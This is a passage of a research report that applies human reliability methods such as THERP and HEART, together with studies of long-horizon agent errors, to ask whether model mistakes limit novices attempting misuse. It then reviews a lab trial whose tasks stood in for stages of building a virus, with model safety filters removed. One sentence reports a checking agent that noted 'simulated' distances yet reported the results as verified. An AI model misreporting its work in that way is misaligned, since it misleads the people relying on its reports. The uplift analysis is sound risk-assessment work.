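There are published error rates for laboratory work, at least in hospitals. In the 1990s Mario Plebani and Paolo Carraro counted 189 mistakes in 40,490 analyses at a hospital laboratory in Padua, or about one in 200. More than two thirds happened before the analysis itself, at stages such as ordering the test and collecting the sample. The figure shows roughly what a trained organisation can achieve, but it can't stand in for *h* because it counts mistakes per analysis instead of per step, includes only those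 the researchers identified, and comes from staff who did this work every day. The Active Site trial is much closer to the case in question because its participants were novices.

### How accurate the estimates are

The methods give only rough answers, even for the trained workers they describe. In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a test of THERP, HEART and a third method, JHEDI. Thirty British analysts, ten for each method, estimated the error probabilities of thirty tasks for which the researchers had real data. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% were within a factor of three. No method was clearly better than the others. According to Bell and Williams, later studies of HEART similarly showed that its estimates broadly correlate with known data.

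An estimate within a factor of ten of the true error rate may be good enough for a plant's risk assessment, because the risks range over many orders of magnitude and the analyst mainly wants to know which ones to worry about. Judging a fifty-step procedure requires more accuracy. If the estimate is 1% per step and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of completing all fifty steps could be anywhere from 95% to 0.5%. About a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's test were off by more than a factor of ten.

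The most ambitious test, an international study described by the NRC, used real control room crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform, and a group of experts compared the predictions with what the crews did. The study covered nine actions in response to a ruptured steam generator tube and four in response to a loss of feedwater. Different teams' predictions for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams used the same method and still disagreed considerably, so choosing one standard method would not remove the spread.

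Simulator studies also have trouble testing the low error rates that matter most in a long procedure. Fourteen crews took part in the tube rupture scenarios. If the true chance of an error on a step is 1%, all fourteen will get it right about 87% of the time, and they would probably all get it right at 0.1% too. So the study could show whether analysts recognised the difficult actions, but not whether crews get an easy one wrong once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand.

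The method's rankings are more reliable than its absolute numbers, which is roughly what Swain and Guttmann originally claimed for it. The most relevant ranking here is that inexperience raises error rates more when a step requires judgment than when it only requires following an instruction. THERP increases its error estimates for novices more on dynamic tasks, and SPAR-H's multiplier for inexperience is more than three times as large for a diagnosis as for an action. SPAR-H descends from THERP, so these findings are not independent, but HEART, which has a separate origin, also gives far higher error rates for complex and unfamiliar tasks than for following a procedure. An estimate of *h* for a novice should therefore at least separate the steps that need a diagnosis from those that don't, because a single average would hide the steps where good advice could help most.

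## Allowing for linked errors, checks and second attempts

Knowing *h* exactly would not be enough to predict how often a novice succeeds, because a real beginner may carry one misunderstanding through several steps, notice some mistakes in time, and start again after a failure.

### THERP's equations for linked errors

Dependence is a link between steps by which success or failure at one changes the odds at another. An analyst using THERP chooses one of five levels of dependence for each pair of consecutive tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the equations, in which *k* is the chance of failing the second task if it stood alone:

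| Level of dependence | Chance of failing the second task after failing the first | If *k* is 1% | If *k* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% | 5% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 15.1% | 18.6% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

All five are versions of one formula, *k* + *a*(1 − *k*), where *a* is the degree of dependence and takes the values 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 from the zero level upwards. The formula moves the error rate a fraction *a* of the way from its base value to 1. When *k* is small, the result is close to *a*, so the choice of level matters more than the base error rate. Matching equations for success move the chance of getting the second task right the same fraction of the way to 1 after someone gets the first one right.

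Analysts have to use judgment to choose the level. The 1980 draft of the NRC handbook, by Swain and Guttmann, advises them to assume a stronger link when two tasks are close in time, place or purpose. It illustrates the levels with someone checking their own tax return. If they add up a column again straight away, in the same order, the dependence is high. If they add from the bottom up, it is low but not zero, because they may misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If they redo the sums the next day without looking at the first set, the two results are practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, they will probably misread it the same way again, however long they wait. A beginner's misunderstandings are likely to be more like misreading the instruction than like making a slip in addition.

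Yang and Park note that the fractions had no documented technical basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. The 1980 draft calls them interim values, chosen to give believable answers. Spacing the levels at roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters was tried but dropped because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. A logarithmic scale was also rejected because it made double failures look unrealistically rare.

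Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data. They counted how often student operators who failed one action while starting up a simulated reactor also failed a later one. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, so even the lowest was above THERP's moderate level.

These estimates are probably too high. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials, in which only one or two students failed both actions. A pair in which no student failed both would have scored zero, but the published table includes no such pair. Yang and Park also set *k* at 0.1%, SPAR-H's base rate for an action, although a third of the students failed one of the actions. In the pair with the lowest estimate, one of the five students who failed the first action also failed the second. If the students' basic error rate for the second action was 10%, the estimated degree of dependence falls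 from 20% to 11%.

*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) points out that the equations can also conflict with the laws of probability. If one event happens 70% of the time and another happens 4% of the time, the second can happen in at most 5.7% of the cases where the first does, however strong the link. THERP's equation for low dependence gives 8.8%. This conflict arises only if *k* is the second event's overall rate, whereas THERP defines *k* as the rate for that task in isolation. It also disappears when every step has the same error rate, as in the examples below. Herberger and Boring also object that the equations leave out negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely, for example because it makes the person more careful. The THERP handbook acknowledges negative dependence but describes it as rare in nuclear plants.

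### Why links between errors can raise the chance of success

Errors that cluster in the same people raise the chance of a flawless run but make checks less useful. If 100 builders each do two steps of an assembly and ten go wrong at each step, independent errors leave about 81 builders with both steps right and one with both wrong. If the same ten go wrong both times, 90 get both steps right and ten get both wrong.

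When the second step is a check on the first, the attempt fails only if both go wrong, so the link raises the number of failures from one to ten. When both steps must go right, the link cuts the number of failures from 19 to ten. The builders make 20 errors with or without the link, but fewer builders make them when the errors are linked.

The NRC handbook has an example with both effects. Three tasks have base error rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. This dependence makes it nearly 1,800 times more likely that all three tasks fail than if they were independent, but it cuts the chance that at least one fails from 0.90% to 0.63%.

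The next table applies THERP's equations to an abstract fifty-step procedure with a 5% error rate at each step, where any uncorrected error makes the procedure fail. In the middle column, each step is linked to the one before, and nobody checks the work. In the right-hand column, the steps are independent, and someone checks each one. The checker also has a base error rate of 5%, each check is linked to the original work, and the builder corrects every error the checker finds. These figures, like the others in this section for fifty-step procedures, are illustrations.

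| Level of dependence | All fifty steps right: linked steps, no checks | All fifty steps right: independent steps, linked checks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8% | 88% |
| Low | 9% | 78% |
| Moderate | 11% | 63% |
| High | 27% | 26% |
| Complete | 95% | 8% |

Positive dependence between steps can raise the chance of success above *p*ⁿ, but the gain is small unless the dependence is strong. The handbook usually assumes no dependence between the steps of a written procedure once someone has started following it. If that assumption is right, *p*ⁿ needs no correction for dependence.

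The gain also depends on what the 95% measures. If it is the average for everyone who reaches a step, including people who have already made mistakes, then those who have made none do better than 95%, and more people finish without a mistake. But if 95% is the success rate of people who have made no mistakes so far, the chance of a flawless run is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, however strongly one error leads to another.

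Analysts who use these methods to study misuse need to check whether each simplification makes failure look more or less likely. Bell and Swain's procedure for the NRC leaves recovery from errors out of the first calculation and adds it only for accident sequences that look important. The NRC's more recent *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) counts the ways one failure makes another more likely, and notes that current practice gives no credit for an earlier success. These choices tend to overstate the chance of failure, which is cautious at a power plant but would understate the danger in a study of misuse.

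### What recovery does to the sum

Recovery means noticing an error and correcting it before it ruins the result. If a step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the person recovers from a share *c* of those errors, the chance that an error remains is *e*(1 − *c*). The chance of completing *n* steps is then (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. With fifty independent steps, the results are:

| Error rate per step | No recovery | A fifth of errors caught | Half caught | Four fifths caught |
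|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 13% | 28% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% | 45% | 61% | 82% |
| 1% | 61% | 67% | 78% | 90% |

Suppose the only errors are in the model's advice, and that a novice catches and corrects a fifth of them while an expert corrects four fifths. If both get the same advice from a model that is wrong on 5% of steps, the expert succeeds 61% of the time and the novice 13%. To do as well as the expert, the novice would need a model that is wrong on only 1.25% of steps.

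This is the formal reason why one model may serve an expert and a novice differently, and why we cannot judge how much a model's errors limit a user from its error rate alone. The expert's advantage shrinks as the model's error rate falls. At a 5% error rate the expert is nearly five times as likely to succeed as the novice, but at 1% only about a third more likely. The shares of errors that experts and novices catch are assumptions here, and how far they differ in practice is an empirical question.

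To recover from an error, a novice has to notice it and then fix it. Whitehead (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, similarly divides recovery into diagnosing the problem and acting on it. If *D* is the chance that the diagnosis fails and *A* is the chance that the action fails, the chance of no recovery is *D* + *A* − *DA*. A novice who notices half of all errors and can fix 40% of those recovers from 20% of all errors, which gives the 13% success rate in the table. If a chatbot helped this novice fix 80% of the errors they noticed, the recovery rate would be 40% and the success rate about 22%. So a model can introduce errors at some steps and still help its user recover from other errors.

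Time also limits recovery. In Whitehead's method, the time available for diagnosis is the total time available minus the time the repair takes. If the glue on a balance's pivot sets in an hour, and realigning the beam takes 20 minutes, the builder has 40 minutes to notice that the beam is crooked. A builder who notices after 50 minutes has diagnosed the fault correctly but can't finish the repair before the glue sets.

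A second person also helps less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest. In one of Bell and Swain's examples for the NRC, an operator under stress has a 2% chance of skipping a step while a colleague works in the same room. If the colleague were an independent check with the same error rate, both would miss the step only 0.04% of the time. But because the colleague is busy giving instructions over the telephone and mostly trusts the operator, Bell and Swain judged the dependence between the two workers' errors to be high. That raises the chance that both miss the step to 1.02%, so the colleague catches only about half of the omissions.

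A builder who asks a chatbot to check its own instructions may have a similar problem. If the second answer were independent of the first and equally reliable, the check could raise success over fifty steps from 8% to 88%. If the two answers were highly dependent, success would rise to only 26%. Both figures assume that the builder knows which answer to follow when the two disagree, and a novice often won't. Asking a different model might make the answers less dependent, but not if the builder gives both models the same mistaken description of the problem.

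### What repeated attempts add

A low chance of success on one attempt is less reassuring if the person can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *P*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *P*)ᵏ. (Here *k* is the number of attempts and no longer an error rate.) At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 40% after ten attempts and just above half after fourteen.

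Repeated attempts also change the uplift from a model. Suppose a model raises the chance of success on one attempt from 1% to 5%, a fivefold increase but a gain of only four percentage points. Over ten independent attempts, the chance rises from about 10% without the model to 40% with it, a gain of about 31 points. Over fifty attempts, it rises from 39% to 92%, a gain of about 53 points, but the chance with the model is only 2.3 times as high. A trial that gives each participant one attempt could therefore understate the absolute uplift for someone who keeps trying and overstate the relative uplift.

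Independence is a strong assumption here, because the same person usually makes every attempt. In an example from the NRC handbook, a worker walks around a plant once a day and has a 10% chance of noticing a valve in the wrong position on the first day. If thirty different people each did one inspection, the formula would give a 96% chance that at least one of them noticed. But the handbook estimates only about a 20% chance if one person does all thirty, because that person gets used to seeing the valve in the wrong position and the daily chance of noticing it falls to 0.1% by the fifth day. The estimate combines laboratory research on memory with the authors' judgment, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact figures.

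A misconception can have the same effect on repeated attempts. Someone who believes that the red wire goes on the left will put it there every time. In the table below, the average chance of success on a first attempt is always 5%, but the results after many attempts are very different:

| Who can succeed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a 5% chance each time | 5% | 40% | 92% |
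| Half of users, with a 10% chance each time | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One user in ten, with a 50% chance each time | 5% | 10% | 10% |

A first-attempt success rate cannot distinguish these groups. If most users have a misconception that they never discover by failing, extra attempts soon stop helping, and the long-run success rate is the share of users without it. A chatbot that repeats the same wrong instruction whenever the user asks would have a similar effect.

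Kichline and colleagues' guidance for the NRC describes three types of dependence between tasks, and all three could also link one attempt to the next. People may bring the same mistaken understanding to both tasks. The first failure may change the situation, for example by stripping a screw hole. The two tasks may need the same limited resources, so a builder who has used the only spare sensor has none left for another try.

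A failed attempt can also make later ones more likely to succeed. A person who works out why their first balance gave unstable readings has a better chance with the second. If the chance of success started at 5% and rose by five percentage points after each failure, five attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success, compared with 23% for five independent attempts at a constant 5%. How much people learn depends on whether they can tell why an attempt failed, and a beginner learns very little from a balance that simply doesn't work.

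The number of attempts also has practical limits, because each one takes time, money and materials. A builder who needs a full weekend per balance will take more than two months to make ten. People lose patience or can no longer give the work their full attention. If others would want to stop the activity, each purchase and each failure may also alert them. Suppose that one failure in ten ends the effort for any of these reasons. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of ever succeeding is about 34%, even for someone who would otherwise keep trying until they succeeded.

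### Which procedures give people a chance to recover

The same person will recover from more errors in some procedures than in others. Quick, visible feedback helps because it leaves fewer possible causes to check. If the first sign of trouble comes thirty steps after the error, any of those steps could be the cause.

Errors are also easier to notice when their effects are large. In another example from the NRC handbook, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three similar devices, all of which appear to need adjusting. If the apparent fault is small, the handbook assumes that the technician will adjust the first device without suspecting anything, but has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious when the second needs the same adjustment. If the fault is large, the technician has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious at the first device and, failing that, a 99%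 chance at the second. On these estimates, the technician misses one setup error in ten when the fault looks small and one in a thousand when it looks large. The handbook assumes a competent technician who knows what a normal adjustment looks like, and a beginner may not.

Reversible steps help because diagnosing an error is useful only if the person can still correct it. A builder can swap two wires in a minute, but may have to replace a part after stripping its thread. AI agents face the same limit. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs and judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover only 35 of them.

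Intermediate tests let people repeat part of a procedure instead of all of it. If the fifty-step procedure with a 5% error rate per step is divided into five stages of ten steps, each stage succeeds about 60% of the time. With a reliable test after each stage and up to three attempts at each, the whole procedure succeeds about 72% of the time. Without the tests, at least one of three attempts at the whole procedure succeeds only 21% of the time, although both approaches take at most 150 steps. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that a failed stage doesn't damage earlier work.

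The test must also be able to detect the error. If a beginner uses the same mislabelled weight to calibrate the balance and then to test it, the test is completely dependent on the original error, in THERP's terms, and repeating it won't reveal the mistake. A second weight from another supplier probably would.

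## Measuring model error over long tasks

Researchers can test *p*ⁿ directly on AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or opening a web page, receives the result and chooses the next action. No human has to carry out the steps, and the software records all of them. These studies use ordinary tasks, mostly programming, office work and web research.

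If *p*ⁿ is right, an agent should be as reliable at step fifty as at step one, and a mistake should not change the odds of making another. A curve of success against task length can't establish this. Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can bend the curve in the same way as a changing hazard rate, so studies that score the individual steps of a run are more useful.

### Accuracy as a run goes on

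Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, 100 times each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy at each turn also fell over the run, whereas *p*ⁿ is based on a constant accuracy.

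To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

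The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore matter little for the best current models. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one go. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. But these steps are trivial, and the researchers say doing well on them is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

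*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a similar decline across 10,664 runs by nine models, six of them open and three small commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The tasks were artificial, such as tracking several account balances or following a hidden chain of links. Mittal fitted three types of curve to each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, *p*ⁿ, which assumes that step accuracy stays constant, fitted best in 28. Yet average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third.

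Mittal's conclusion that the hazard rate rises during a run doesn't follow, because a hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed, and this average also includes long runs that have. Once an account balance is wrong, later balances will usually be wrong too, so old errors could produce the whole decline even if new errors became no more likely. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether the model added each new number correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

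The formula *p*ⁿ also fits the hidden-chain results badly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links, so the formula predicts 76% with sixteen, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. The samples were small (probably about fifteen runs each, judging by the published rates), but the gap is too large to be chance.

The formula can also mislead when it is applied to an average reliability. Mittal projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, although the average step reliability of 0.61 would give only a 2% chance of completing eight. The projection probably averages separate curves for each model and task, some of which hardly decline. If so, an analyst who averaged the reliabilities before applying *p*ⁿ would conclude that long tasks are nearly impossible, when some models could do some of them almost every time.

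The two studies found opposite effects from hiding the earlier part of a run from the model. Hiding it helped in Sinha and colleagues' task, where the latest total contains everything the model needs. In Mittal's tasks, shortening the history made success fall faster, perhaps because the model lost some of its own earlier reasoning.

### Success on longer tasks

On more realistic tasks, success falls less regularly as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, as short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) or very long (more than 2 hours). Each model attempted each task three times under each of two set-ups, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the standard set-up, average success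 fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on very long ones.

The researchers say that reliability falls faster than *p*ⁿ predicts for most models. For their comparison, they treat a medium task as twice the length of a short one and a long task as four times the length, so the predictions are the square and the fourth power of the success rate on short tasks. They give two examples of models that did worse than predicted. Their results allow the same check for all ten:

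| Model | Short | Medium: predicted | Medium: actual | Long: predicted | Long: actual | Very long: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 88% | 96% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
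| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% | 55% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% | 56% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |

On medium tasks, five models did worse than the formula predicts. On long tasks only two did, and one of them, GLM-4.5 Air, fell short by well under the margin of error. If very long tasks count as eight times as long as short ones, all ten models beat the prediction, most of them easily. So the claim that performance declines faster than geometrically holds for some models at some lengths, but not for most models on the longest tasks, which matter most here.

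How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight actions from an agent, whereas programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

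Khanal and colleagues attribute the declines they found to linked errors, because an agent that forms a wrong idea tends to keep it. As evidence, they point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of short runs but 25% of very long ones. That could equally be because long tasks have harder first parts. The test software may also have contributed to the declines, because it stopped any agent that repeated an action three times within six steps or used up its text allowance, and some of those agents might have recovered.

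### Errors that follow errors

The best evidence that errors cluster comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 2,518 runs by models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and programming and computer-terminal tasks also had labels for every step. In programming, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

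In programming, these rates imply that about 5% of steps are wrong. If those errors were spread at random, about a quarter of runs of average length (28 steps) would contain no errors. Because the errors come in bursts, about 43% of such runs contain none.

The comparison can't show how much one error causes the next. A hard task produces errors throughout, so a wrong step is partly a sign that the task is hard. Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses repeated runs of the same tasks, and estimates that a step off the usual route to a solution raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off it. That is smaller than the increases Rahman and colleagues found, but the measures differ, since an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong.

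### How often agents recover

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends largely on the feedback it gets afterwards. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Programming agents did so 72% of the time and terminal agents only 19%. The programming agents' written reasoning overlooked the error in 76% of cases, but they succeeded because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Terminal agents usually realised that something was wrong, but had no such feedback to guide them to a fix.

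As a rough calculation, suppose 43% of programming runs contain no mistake and agents recover in 72% of the rest. About 84% of runs would then succeed, about twice as many as if every mistake made the run fail. The same calculation for terminal tasks, which average 33 steps, gives about 32% instead of 17%. The true rates would be lower, because about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, without a single decisive mistake. Even so, feedback affects the success rate more than whether the error rate is 3% or 5%.

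Newer models seem to correct their own errors more often. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Two AI models labelled the errors and three researchers checked the labels. Agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. If both made errors equally often, the newer model would leave about 37% fewer uncorrected. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, but those that corrected only some errors did no better (18.0%) than those that corrected none (20.6%).

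In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues report much lower recovery rates for even newer models. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on long office tasks, located the decisive error in each, and restarted the model either just after the error or up to 25 steps later. GPT 5.5 could complete 85.0% of the tasks from a clean start but recovered in only 21.7% of the restarts. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7%, and no open model recovered in more than 12.0%.

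This is compatible with Duan and colleagues' findings, because the two studies sampled different errors. Duan and colleagues counted errors in ordinary runs, including those that agents quickly fixed. Hu and colleagues used only errors that had led to failure, and only 27 of those failed runs came from GPT 5.5. The results suggest that strong models fix many of their mistakes quickly but have trouble finding the rest.

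Most of those remaining errors left no sign at first. They went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the end. No model recovered when it restarted 25 steps after the error, by which time the relevant screenshot was no longer among the 20 it could see. Warning a model that it had made an error helped a little, but telling it where the error was helped far more, raising the recovery rate by up to 20 percentage points. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival game, similarly found that most agents eventually recovered from errors the game reported but often left out steps when nothing prompted them.

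Agents also fail to use evidence they already have. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error first appeared a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

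Those percentages come entirely from annotations by Claude, an AI model, and the researchers had no human annotations of the same fields to compare them with. They did have an independent human label for the decisive step in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the error within one step of it in 59% of those runs. The larger problem is that they studied only failed runs. Any run that an agent saved by using contrary evidence would be missing from the sample, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

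Asking another model to find the mistake does not yet work reliably. Rahman and colleagues gave complete runs to six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and even the best identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs that contained one. A small model they trained for the job did better. When they used it to choose among several attempts at the same terminal task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This suggests the weakness comes partly from a lack of suitable training, which developers could supply.

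### Whether the formula is still useful

These results support Chen and colleagues' view that independent compounding is a useful baseline, not a law. Mistral 24B completed 63% of long tasks when the baseline predicted 30%, and that gap is a reason to ask whether those tasks really contain more steps that can ruin the result. The survey found no general theory that predicts whether a given agent will do better or worse than the baseline.

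Chen and colleagues also argue that when errors don't compound steadily, runs split into those that go well and those that collapse, rather than declining more gently. Their main example is a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. The loops didn't seem to be caused by the model running out of room for its history.

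Occasional collapse is a problem for a company that relies on an agent, because the company can't tell which run will be disastrous. It also weakens the argument that errors protect against misuse, because someone who can start again needs only one good run.

### What carries over to a person following advice

None of these studies measures *a*, the chance that a model's advice for a step is right. An agent's 3% error rate per step includes mistakes in carrying out actions as well as in choosing them, and a programming step is not equivalent to an instruction for a beginner. Putting 97% into the formula for a fifty-step procedure would give 22%, which looks precise but has very little evidence to support it.

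The findings about recovery are more useful, but recovery works differently when a person carries out the steps. An agent's wrong action takes effect immediately, and the next step starts from the result. A person building a balance can compare the chatbot's instruction with the diagram in the kit, see that the wires don't match, and stop before a second error follows from the first. Or the builder may trust the instruction, connect the wires wrongly and tell the chatbot that everything looks fine. The chatbot then has less information than a programming agent does, because a beginner's description is often less exact than an error message. On a physical task with few visible signs of trouble, the terminal agents' 19% may be a better guide than the programming agents' 72%, though neither figure comes from people following advice.

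People also ask questions one at a time. If a builder opens a new conversation for each of thirty questions, the model's earlier mistakes can't influence its later answers in the way Sinha and colleagues describe, but the model also can't correct those mistakes because they aren't in the new conversation. The builder has to remember what has happened and decide what to mention. A beginner who doesn't know that an early step matters will probably leave it out, and the model will then lack information it needs, much like Hu and colleagues' agents after the crucial screenshot had disappeared.

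Alternatively, the builder may ask for a complete plan at the start. One wrong assumption can then affect half the plan, so the model's errors are not thirty separate risks. Agents are bad at recovering from this kind of error. In Hu and colleagues' tests, no model recovered from a planning error without a hint. Flawed plans were also common in the Active Site trial.

These studies also tested older or weaker models, so their error rates are probably too high for the best models available to a novice now. Sinha and colleagues' experiments on the effect of earlier mistakes used open models from 2025 or before. Mittal's commercial models were small and already old, and Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models, which they expect to be more reliable. Very weak models can make the results look especially bad. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of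 its wrong steps. Duan and colleagues tested nothing newer than Kimi K2.5, although they used a much more recent model, GPT-6.1, to help label the errors.

Silent errors may remain a problem for longer. GPT 5.5 failed far fewer tasks than the weaker models in Hu and colleagues' study, but when it did fail, it usually could not find the cause by itself. A novice using such a model would get fewer bad instructions, but the remaining ones would tend to be hard for both the model and the novice to recognise.

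## Testing the claim on novices in a laboratory

A laboratory trial measures how often a person and a model succeed together, without first having to estimate *a* or *h*. Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial so far, for Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It is the best available test of whether model error limits novices, although the researchers didn't design it to find out why people failed.

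### How the trial worked

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI models.

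Participants then had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home.

The study had five tasks: a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid, three core tasks and a final measurement task. The core tasks represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One of them was cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate for safety. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

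### What the two groups achieved

Four people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five people without them. Each ratio below is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
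| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Final task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The clearest sign of a benefit is in cell culture, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with models and 42 of 76 succeeded without them. If models made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, and chance would produce a lead at least that large only 2.5% of the time. The first comparison deserves more weight because leaving people out after random assignment can unbalance the groups. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the greater chance that at least one would show a difference by luck. Still, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed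 fewer attempts, so the models probably did help.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% chance that models help at all.

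For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the same analysis gives 1.32 because it also uses data from tasks where more people succeeded. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. It makes a very large uplift unlikely, but models could have doubled success or slightly reduced it, and the result is consistent with either.

The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps. But the steps in each of the four tasks come in order, and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead, so the 22 steps are closer to four independent comparisons than to 22. In an analysis that takes the order into account, the probability that models helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

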